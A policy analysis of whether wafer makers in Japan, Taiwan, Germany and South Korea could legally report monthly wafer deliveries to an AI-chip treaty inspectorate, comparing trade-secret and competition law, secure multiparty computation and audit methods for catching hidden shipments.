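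The EU Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission a broader power for emergencies. If the EU declares a semiconductor crisis, the Commission can ask companies about their capacity, production and supply problems. It can fine a company up to €300,000, about 0.02 percent of Siltronic's yearly sales, for refusing to answer or giving false information. A company that receives a similar request from a country outside the EU has to tell the Commission, so that the Commission can ask for the same data.

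The EU is revising its Chips Act. The most useful change for an inspectorate would be a power to collect data routinely, not only in a declared crisis, because Siltronic would then already have the staff and systems to report. The Commission would still need a separate legal basis to pass customer figures to an international body. There is a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where German operators have for decades sent their nuclear material records to the Commission, which forwards reports to the IAEA.

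Siltronic describes itself as the only wafer maker based outside Asia and says it contributes to Europe's "technological sovereignty". Its former parent, the chemical company Wacker, owned 30.83 percent of it in early 2022 and intended to sell that stake in the medium term, according to Wacker's *Merger of Siltronic with GlobalWafers Does Not Materialize* (2022). Siltronic has no wafer plant in China, so Chinese pressure would come mainly through its sales there and through customers that do business in China.

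The best evidence of German policy towards Siltronic is its failed €4.35 billion sale to GlobalWafers. Germany's economics ministry neither approved nor refused the sale by the deadline of 31 January 2022. Taiwan News reported that a ministry spokesperson said there had not been enough time to finish the review, particularly of the Chinese competition approval granted ten days before the deadline.

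That explanation is only partly convincing. China's approval did come late, and Berlin had good reason to study its conditions, such as the duty to keep supplying Chinese customers. But the companies had announced the sale more than a year before, so the ministry had had plenty of time to review everything else. It could also have cleared the sale if it had wanted to badly enough. Taiwan News, citing Nikkei, noted that several European chip makers relied on Siltronic as their only source of specialised wafers. Most likely, Berlin was reluctant to lose control of Germany's only large wafer maker and let the sale lapse at the deadline.

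The episode shows that Germany treats wafer supply as a security matter and will let a large deal fail over it. That could help or hinder a treaty. A government that wants to keep Siltronic in European hands may also want to keep its customer list there. But a foreign owner gains permanent control over a company, whereas an inspectorate would receive only limited data under rules Germany helped write.

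### South Korea

South Korean secrecy law mainly covers technology, but officials have interpreted it broadly. The *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines industrial technology as methods and technical information that the authorities have designated. A list of customers and quantities doesn't obviously fit that definition. The country's general trade-secret law can protect such a list, with up to 15 years in prison for leaks abroad, but it is aimed at people who seek improper gain or want to harm the owner.

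Officials may decide that quantities reveal technology. In 2018, sick workers and bereaved families wanted to see reports on chemical exposure at Samsung's chip plants. An expert panel at South Korea's industry ministry judged that the reports contained "national core technology", the most protected category, partly because outsiders might infer Samsung's methods from the names and monthly amounts of the chemicals each plant used.

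Monthly wafer deliveries reveal much less about a process than a list of chemicals does, but a Korean ministry could still cite this decision to refuse an inspectorate. The following year, the legislature added an article that generally forbids state bodies to disclose information on national core technology. The article allows exceptions when disclosure is unlikely to harm national security or the economy, but officials must first consult those affected, get the industry minister's consent and refer the case to a committee that includes a nominee of an intelligence agency. A treaty would need a law exempting wafer reports from this procedure, because the committee could otherwise delay them indefinitely.

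Policy is moving towards more protection. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes December 2024 amendments that raised penalties and let officials order companies to find out whether they own core technology.

South Korea also has a law, in force since June 2024, that aims to prevent supply chain disruptions, according to the IEA's *Framework Act on Supply Chain Stabilisation Support for Economic Security*. The finance ministry coordinates it in consultation with the National Intelligence Service. The law gives officials a reason to learn where Korean fabs get their wafers, although its purpose is to protect the Korean economy. South Korea's one prominent statement on sharing chip data with a foreign authority came from its trade ministry, which expressed concern about the US request of 2021.

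SK Siltron is South Korea's only maker of silicon wafers for chips. Doosan, an industrial group that also tests chips and makes circuit-board materials, agreed on 31 July 2026 to buy 70.6 percent of it from SK Group for 2.3 trillion won. The sale still needs regulators' approval and isn't due to close until 31 January 2027, according to Bizhankook's *Doosan Signs Final Agreement to Acquire SK Siltron*. Until then, SK remains the owner. The sale doesn't include the other 29.4 percent, in which SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has the economic interest.

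The sale matters because SK Siltron supplies more than half of SK Hynix's wafers by value, according to *7개월 진통 끝 두산 품에···SK, SK실트론 2.3조에 팔았다(종합)* (고, 2026). SK Siltron's records would therefore cover a large share of the silicon that goes into AI memory. The two companies currently belong to the same group, so inspectors would have reason to doubt that the supplier's figures were independent of the customer's.

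Doosan's ownership would weaken that tie, but SK Hynix's parent group, SK, would still gain when SK Siltron sold more wafers. Bizhankook reports that for eight years from 2027, SK will receive about 28 percent of the wafer maker's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation above a yearly threshold. That is 40 percent of what its former 70.6 percent share of the excess would have been. SK can also receive extra payments when certain products complete quality certification.

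Doosan has its own reason to avoid offending customers. It wants to raise SK Siltron's yearly revenue from about 2 trillion won to 3 trillion by 2031, partly by finding new customers for wafers for non-memory chips. A supplier trying to win TSMC's business would not want to be the only one reporting TSMC's orders.

### Plants in other countries

Several wafer makers have plants outside their home countries, so the location of a company's headquarters doesn't determine which law applies to every wafer it makes. Siltronic has large plants in Singapore and a smaller one in Oregon. Shin-Etsu makes wafers in Malaysia, Taiwan, Scotland and the United States, and GlobalWafers has plants in Europe, Asia and Texas.

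Germany could order Siltronic to report its worldwide sales, because the parent company has access to its subsidiaries' accounts. But a Singaporean subsidiary signs its own contracts and owes its customers confidentiality under Singaporean law. Singapore's courts generally accept legal compulsion as a defence to breaching confidentiality, though they might not accept an order from a foreign government. Samsung, a Siltronic customer, owned a minority stake in one of the Singaporean subsidiaries as of 2020, so it could also object as a shareholder.

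The simplest solution is for Singapore to join the treaty and collect reports from plants on its territory. Singapore already belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it has experience with this kind of reporting. Each plant would report what it shipped, whatever its owner's nationality, which would also stop two countries from counting the same wafers. The United States could do the same for the plants in Texas, Oregon and Washington state.

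Collecting records from the countries where wafers are made would partly protect the treaty if a supplier's home country refused to take part. If Taiwan stayed out, inspectors could still learn about wafers that GlobalWafers made in Texas, Italy or Japan. They would miss the wafers it made in Taiwan, including those delivered to TSMC's fabs there.

### Would the companies fight a reporting law?

Wafer makers would probably share customer volumes if the alternative were no treaty. They would do so even though a cap on AI chips would reduce their sales and reporting would only add paperwork and anger their customers.

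Wafer makers would lose some sales, but they would still sell most of their output for phones, cars and ordinary computers. Ten million processors the size of an H100 take fewer than 240,000 wafers at a yield of 70 percent, or about 0.2 percent of a year's world supply by area. The true loss would be larger, because the accompanying memory needs several times as much silicon and data centres use many other chips.

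Wafer makers would become more willing to share customer volumes once a treaty looked likely. Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments could restrict wafer sales instead of monitoring them, and a wafer maker would much rather report a sale than lose it. Companies in that position usually stop opposing the rule and argue about its details, such as how often they must report and who sees the figures.

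Suppliers' fear of losing Chinese customers would last longer. If Chinese fabs believed that foreign suppliers' reports would reach Washington, they would have another reason to buy from Eswin, a Chinese wafer maker. Requiring Chinese wafer makers to report the same data would remove that reason in principle, but it would reassure foreign suppliers only if they trusted China to enforce the rule. Without enforcement, they might report honestly while their Chinese rivals quietly offered customers more secrecy.

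Governments would have to weigh these complaints against American pressure. CSIS concludes that missing legal powers can't fully explain why allies have been slower than the United States to restrict chip exports to China, and that willingness and enforcement capacity also matter. The same is probably true of reporting customer volumes. All four governments could write the necessary law, but some would be more reluctant than others.

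### The four countries compared

| | Japan | Taiwan | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Targets improper gain or harm; a legal duty to report should be a defence | Severe penalties for unauthorised disclosure, especially to mainland China | Expressly allows disclosures that another law requires | Targets improper gain or harm; officials may also treat quantities as protected technology |
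| Power to demand data today | Mostly a duty to try to answer; firmer for subsidised companies and exporters | Export permits | Export records; EU requests in a declared crisis | Unclear for customer volumes; growing official interest in supply chains |
| Wafer maker and owner | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, no controlling shareholder | GlobalWafers, with a Taiwanese company as largest shareholder | Siltronic, with Wacker holding 30.83% in early 2022 | SK Siltron, owned by SK until the sale to Doosan closes |
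| Main exposure to China | Wafer sales, Shin-Etsu's other products and its need for rare earths | A plant in China and the threat to Taiwan itself | Wafer sales | Wafer sales and customers' business in China |
| Official position on sharing chip data | None well known | Objected to the US request in 2021 | None well known; EU law makes companies report foreign requests in a crisis | Expressed concern about the US request in 2021 |
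| Route into a treaty | Ordinary membership | Three-way agreement or membership as a customs territory | Membership, probably together with the EU | Ordinary membership |

The following judgements are inferences, and the percentages are rough guesses. They apply if the United States and China have both joined a treaty that requires every large wafer maker, including those in China, to report its monthly deliveries to each fab. Without a legal duty, the chance that wafer makers would report these deliveries is below 5 percent in every country.

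**Japan's wafer makers would likely share customer volumes, with a probability of about 80 percent.** The legal changes needed are manageable, the government works closely with Washington on chip controls, and both companies already report to the state on other matters. Opposition from Shin-Etsu could delay or weaken the legal changes.

**Wafer makers in Germany would likely share customer volumes, with a probability of about 75 percent.** Of the four countries, Germany has the trade-secret law that best accommodates such sharing, and it already has a channel for nuclear reports through the EU. The main risks are slow negotiations in Brussels and a demand that European data stay in Europe.

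**South Korea** is somewhat more likely than not to share customer volumes (about 65 percent). It would probably join a treaty that both its main ally and its largest neighbour supported. But it has repeatedly tightened its secrecy laws, and chip makers are so important to its economy that it might agree to report only broad totals.

**The chance that Taiwan would share customer volumes is about even, perhaps 45 percent.** The United States could put strong pressure on it, and there are workable legal ways to report, but the government would be sending information about TSMC to a body that China helped to run. Taiwan is the only one of the four that would probably find reporting easier if China stayed out of the treaty. For the other three, China's absence would bring back the risk of retaliation.

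American pressure and a Chinese promise not to retaliate would affect all four countries at once, so the chance that all four report fully is probably higher than the 18 percent it would be if their decisions were independent (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.45). It can't exceed 45 percent, the chance that Taiwan reports fully.

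## How could customer volumes be reported without exposing trade secrets?

Inspectors can check a fab against its suppliers' records using far less information than those records contain. Suppose the three suppliers from the statistical example deliver 25,000, 15,000 and 10,000 wafers a month, and the fab declares that it received 48,000. The deliveries total 50,000, so the declaration omits 2,000 wafers, enough for 60,000 large AI chips a month at the yield assumed earlier. Inspectors need to detect this gap, but they don't need to know how the fab divides its orders among the suppliers.

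### Why wafer makers may not see each other's figures

Competition law generally stops rival companies from sharing recent sales figures, because the figures make it easier to avoid competing. Suppose the second supplier quietly cuts its price and takes orders for 3,000 wafers a month from the largest one. The largest supplier sees its deliveries fall to 22,000, but it can't tell whether a rival undercut it or the fab is making fewer chips. If it also knew that the fab still received 50,000 wafers, it would know that a rival had taken the orders and could match the price at once. Price cuts win little business when rivals match them at once, so suppliers would offer fewer of them and fabs would pay more.

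Even a total would expose trade secrets in this case, because so few companies contribute to it. The smallest supplier can subtract its own 10,000 wafers and learn that the other two deliver 40,000 combined. If the fab had only two suppliers, each could work out the other's figure exactly. With three, any two that shared their figures could work out the third's. A supplier acting alone can still narrow the range if it knows something about its competitors. For example, if the largest knows that the smallest can't supply the fab with more than 12,000 wafers, the second must be delivering between 13,000 and 25,000.

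The economists Awaya and Krishna used a model to show that even aggregate sales figures can support near-perfect collusion if companies can infer their rivals' conduct from them, according to the background paper in the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a collection written for a meeting of competition officials.

In the classic European case, eight tractor manufacturers and importers in the United Kingdom pooled their sales figures through a trade association, which sent each member the others' exact figures. In *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992), the European Commission ruled that exact quantities are trade secrets between competitors in a market where four firms hold about 80 percent. It objected even to totals when they covered fewer than ten tractors, but it accepted a yearly exchange of figures that were a year old. John Deere challenged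 the decision and lost in 1994, according to the *Opinion of Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer* (1997). Rural News Group's *UK tractor sales 2021* (2023) notes that the industry still publishes sales by brand only after 12 months.

South Korea and Japan, which both make wafers, limit the sales data that competitors may share. South Korea's rules bar competitors from exchanging data such as shipment volumes, sales volumes and inventory levels if this substantially restricts competition, according to the country's note for the OECD. In the first case under these rules, the authorities fined four banks about 270 billion won for sharing lending terms, and the banks have appealed. Japan lets a trade association collect members' past sales and publish them in rough form without individual figures. But Japan's note for the OECD describes a building-component market in which the top three makers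 held 70 percent and some uses had only two or three suppliers. The Japan Fair Trade Commission warned that even publishing demand forecasts for each use might break the law in that market. The market for 300 mm epitaxial wafers was at least as concentrated in 2020, when the top three makers held about 80 percent.

These laws limit what competitors learn from one another, so a wafer maker can report to an authority as long as its rivals don't see the report. The EU's note for the OECD says the European ban doesn't cover exchanges that a law requires, but does cover those that officials only encourage. Companies should share no more than the law requires. If a company could reasonably have foreseen that a third party would pass its figures to competitors, and accepted that risk, it may be liable. Siltronic would therefore have both legal and commercial reasons to ask who else could see its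 reports.

### Four ways to report

The table applies four possible arrangements to the example. It assumes that the two larger suppliers are Japanese and the smallest is German.

| Arrangement | What inspectors learn | What a rival or hostile state could learn | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tips about unusual orders | Probably nothing | The customer named in a leaked tip | Any supplier, by staying silent |
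| National authorities pass on totals | 40,000 wafers from Japan and 10,000 from Germany | The German supplier's exact figure, and each Japanese supplier's if the other sees the total | A supplier, or a government protecting it |
| An independent accountant or secretariat compares the figures | A gap of 2,000 and, if the rules allow, which supplier it involves | Every figure, if someone steals the files | A supplier, or the accountant |
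| Encrypted computation | A total of 50,000, or only an alarm | Very little, unless the computers' operators pool their data | A supplier, or an operator who alters a result |

Voluntary tips expose the least because they leave out most sales. They would also probably miss the 2,000 wafers. If the fab spread the extra orders proportionally, the three suppliers would receive orders for about 1,000, 600 and 400 more wafers, an increase of roughly 4 percent each, which no sales manager would find strange. If it ordered all 2,000 from the smallest supplier, that supplier's deliveries would rise by a quarter, from 8,000 to 10,000. Someone might notice, but the supplier would have little reason to question a large order it had just won.

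An individual employee could report the order instead. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The supplier's staff may not know that there is a violation. A company could also report a rival's best customer out of malice, so inspectors would have to check each tip before acting on it.

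National totals provide much less secrecy than they appear to. Germany, Taiwan and South Korea each have only one large wafer maker, so Germany's total for a fab would be Siltronic's sales to it. Japan has two, and either could work out the other's figure by subtraction. Authorities could hide each company's sales by adding up deliveries to many fabs, but then the total would no longer be useful. If Japan and Germany together reported 500,000 wafers for ten fabs, 2,000 missing wafers would be 0.4 percent of the total, and inspectors couldn't tell which fab had received them. Inspectors need a total for each fab that covers all its suppliers, and no single country can provide that when the suppliers are in several countries.

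A government could also change the figures before passing them on. If the smallest supplier's authority reported 8,000 wafers instead of 10,000, the total would match the fab's declaration exactly. A government would be most tempted to do this when the supplier and the fab are both in its own country, because it could then falsify both sides of the comparison.

### An independent accountant or secretariat

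An accountant who receives every figure can do the most useful check, comparing each supplier's report with the fab's own list of deliveries. If the fab lists 25,000, 15,000 and 8,000 wafers, the missing wafers came from the smallest supplier, and the accountant knows whose records to examine. The accountant might give inspectors only the result of the check.

Competition lawyers already recommend something like this. The law firm Steptoe says that companies in regulatory cooperation very commonly appoint an independent trustee to collect their data under non-disclosure agreements, verify it and combine it. Under the EU's guidelines, as summarised by another law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, members of a data pool should usually see only their own data and the final aggregate. For a fab with three suppliers, even the aggregate reveals too much, so the accountant should send the suppliers nothing.

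In Taiwan in 2024, Dell and eleven companies in its supply chain, including some in the chip business, planned to buy renewable electricity together. A factory's electricity use closely tracks how busy it is, so the companies had to hide their needs from each other. According to Taiwan's note for the OECD, each sent its figure to an independent consulting firm, which combined the figures and found power suppliers. The companies still had to apply to Taiwan's competition authority. The arrangement suggests that chip companies will trust a neutral recipient with a figure that partly reveals their output, at least when they choose the recipient and get cheaper or cleaner power in return. Under a treaty, they would not choose the accountant who receives their figures or get such a benefit for reporting.

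A neutral intermediary can still share too much data. Spain's competition authority found in 2019 that the tobacco wholesaler Logista had given cigarette makers detailed daily data on one another's sales. A court later overturned the finding because the authority hadn't proved harm to competition.

The larger problem is theft, because the accountant's files would show how many wafers every monitored fab receives and from whom, and an intelligence service could get all of this in a single break-in. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint can expose sensitive information and concentrate power. The accountant could reduce the damage by deleting individual figures after each comparison, but then it couldn't use them to investigate a discrepancy that emerged later.

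### A secure sum

Secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods, can add up the deliveries without collecting the figures in one place. In the simplest version, each supplier splits its figure into three parts that look random and sends each part to a different computer. The American government could run one, the Chinese government another and the inspectorate the third.

The arithmetic works like a car's six-digit mileage counter, which returns to zero after 999,999. The largest supplier picks two parts at random, say 613,204 and 270,551. It chooses 141,245 as the third so the parts add up to 1,025,000, which the counter shows as 25,000. The other suppliers do the same.

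| | American computer | Chinese computer | Inspectorate's computer | Sum on the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier | 613,204 | 270,551 | 141,245 | 25,000 |
| Second supplier | 402,118 | 89,640 | 523,242 | 15,000 |
| Smallest supplier | 718,033 | 455,902 | 836,065 | 10,000 |
| Subtotal on the counter | 733,355 | 816,093 | 500,552 | 50,000 |

Each computer adds up its own column, and the inspectorate adds the three subtotals. The sum is 2,050,000, which the counter shows as 50,000, and that is the true total.

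No operator can work out a supplier's deliveries from its own column. The American computer holds 613,204 from the largest supplier, but that number would have been just as likely if the supplier had delivered 5,000 wafers or 40,000. Even two operators who pooled their columns would learn nothing about a supplier's figure, because the third part could bring the sum to any value. All three would have to collude to recover the figure, and the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to cooperate on that.

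Communications of the ACM's *Sharing Secrets Without Giving Them Away* (2017) illustrates the same idea by counting three people's votes, and the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, does so by averaging three people's wages. It also works in practice. Danish farmers used secure computation in 2008 to set a market price for their beet without revealing their bids, according to IEEE's *Applications of Multiparty Computation*. Companies in the Boston area used it to add up their payrolls for a study of pay gaps, as the Open Data Institute describes. Adding a few numbers each month is much easier than checking AI training, for which Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". No operator has to trust the other two with a whole figure.

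The computers could also compare the total with the fab's declaration and release only an alarm. This takes more steps than a sum, but nobody has to see the total of 50,000 wafers or the declared 48,000. With a tolerance of 2 percent, the limit would be 48,960 wafers and the alarm would sound. With 5 percent, the limit would be 50,400 and it wouldn't. Inspectors should get only one test per period, because someone who could repeat it with different limits could find the exact total, if it was below 100,000, in about 17 tries.

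An operator could still sabotage the result. If the Chinese computer subtracted 2,000 from its subtotal, the final sum would be 48,000, and China could do this without knowing any supplier's figure. More elaborate protocols include checks that catch such changes. An operator could also stop the calculation by refusing to send its subtotal. Lecture notes from Princeton University explain a variant called Shamir's secret sharing, which allows any large enough group to recover the result. If two of the three computers were enough, one refusal wouldn't stop the calculation, but two operators working together could then also expose every supplier's figure.

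A more basic limit of secure computation is that it doesn't check whether the figures suppliers enter are true. If the smallest supplier enters 8,000 instead of 10,000, the computers will correctly add up the inputs and report 48,000 instead of 50,000. Secrecy also makes the lie harder to catch, because nobody sees the 8,000 and can question it. A supplier could also enter a figure that is too high to trigger an alarm at a foreign fab. If the alarm led inspectors to open the fab's books, the supplier's government might learn something from the investigation.

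### Checking the figures

However the reports are collected, somebody has to check them against the suppliers' own records. Auditors could begin with invoices and bank payments. If a supplier sold 10,000 wafers a month at $100 each but reported only 8,000, it would have to explain an extra $200,000 a month in revenue. It could hide the discrepancy by invoicing 8,000 wafers at $125 each. The 25 percent premium might not stand out, because prices for different kinds of 300 mm wafer vary by much more than that.

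Delivery records are harder to disguise because other companies hold copies. Wafers usually travel in boxes of 25, so the missing 2,000 would fill 80 boxes and weigh about 250 kilograms. Auditors could compare the supplier's dispatch log with the carrier's papers and the customs entry, if there was one.

A concrete cartel in Taiwan went further by monitoring its members' plants. Fifteen suppliers in Taoyuan installed monitoring devices and sent the footage to their trade association, which counted delivery trucks to check how much each company had sold. Inspectors could also put cameras at a wafer plant's loading dock, but counting trucks works much better for concrete, because eighty extra boxes of wafers could leave in the same truck as a legitimate order.

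A stock count checks a supplier's reports for all its customers at once. Suppose the smallest supplier begins the month with 40,000 finished wafers, makes 125,000 and ends with 38,000. Its reported shipments should add up to 127,000. If they add up to only 125,000, 2,000 wafers are missing. The supplier could plausibly claim that it had scrapped them, since they are just 1.6 percent of the month's output, so auditors would want to see the scrap or the records of its disposal.

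Auditors could also trace individual wafers by their laser-written codes. They would pick codes at random and ask each customer to confirm which of those wafers it had put into production or stock. A sample of about 190 from the 127,000 shipped wafers would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 2,000 missing ones. The codes have to come from the plant's production records, because a dishonest supplier would leave the hidden wafers out of its sales report. The method also fails if the customer lies about the codes, unless the auditors can inspect the wafers.

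The tractor makers ran a similar system, in which registration forms listed each tractor's serial number. A manufacturer could compare the forms with its delivery records and see where its tractors had gone. Some manufacturers used this to trace and stop dealers who imported tractors from other European countries. An auditor shouldn't share its results with wafer makers, who might likewise use them to find out which customers resell their wafers.

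The inspectorate could combine audits with secure sums without creating a central file. Each wafer maker's auditor would see only that company's books and digitally sign the correct figure. The computers calculating the sum would accept only signed figures, so a wafer maker couldn't enter 8,000 after its auditor had certified 10,000. A corrupt auditor could still certify a false number, so the inspectorate, not the wafer makers, should choose the auditors and change them every few years.

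### What a minimal report would contain

A report could leave out prices, specifications and forecasts and still be useful if it listed new accounts, newly qualified plants and quarterly totals for each fab.

The wafer maker would have a few days to report each new account, giving the customer's name, delivery address, wafer type and first order. This report is the most useful one against an undeclared fab that buys directly, because it could give inspectors about three months' warning before the fab makes its first chips. It reveals little about established customers. The rule should also cover new delivery addresses for existing customers, or a declared company could have wafers sent to a hidden site. Such reports would not help find the 2,000 wafers in the example, which went to a familiar customer at its usual address.

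The second item would be a notice whenever a fab approved wafers from another plant. The notice would tell inspectors which suppliers' deliveries to include in the total, though it would be nearly worthless as an alarm because innocent approvals are so common. If the fab in the example approved a fourth supplier and nobody told the inspectorate, deliveries from the first three could match the declaration while thousands more wafers arrived from the fourth. The fab and the supplier should both have to report the approval, so that inspectors could tell if one of them failed to. A fab that skipped testing might have no approval to report, but a new supplier would still have to report the fab as a new customer.

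Of the three, only the quarterly total would reveal the missing wafers. In the example, the suppliers would report 150,000 wafers and the fab 144,000, a gap of 6,000. Monthly totals would show a gap sooner but would cause more false alarms. A delivery of 2,000 wafers that leaves a supplier on the last day of a month and arrives the next day creates the same monthly gap as the hidden wafers. Over a quarter, a late delivery still creates a gap of only 2,000, which is within a 2 percent tolerance (2,880 wafers), while the 6,000 hidden wafers exceed it.

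Inspectors have to wait longer to get this accuracy. If the hidden deliveries began in January and companies had a month after the end of the quarter to report, inspectors would be alerted at the end of April. By then, the wafers from January would have become about 60,000 chips.

The companies would also have to count the same types of wafer. The industry totals in SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Shipment Statistics* include new test wafers as well as the polished and epitaxial wafers that are made into chips. If the suppliers used that definition and the fab left out 2,000 test wafers a month, the difference in definitions would explain the whole gap between their figures.

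Quarterly totals would still be too sensitive to send back to the suppliers. According to the EU's note, a quarterly exchange may count as frequent in a market where companies change prices only a few times a year, and many wafer makers settle prices with their main customers annually. The totals should go only to the inspectorate, or stay inside the encrypted computation.

These totals would still miss a small programme. If a state took 1,600 wafers from this fab over a year, one late shipment could easily hide the extra 400 a quarter.
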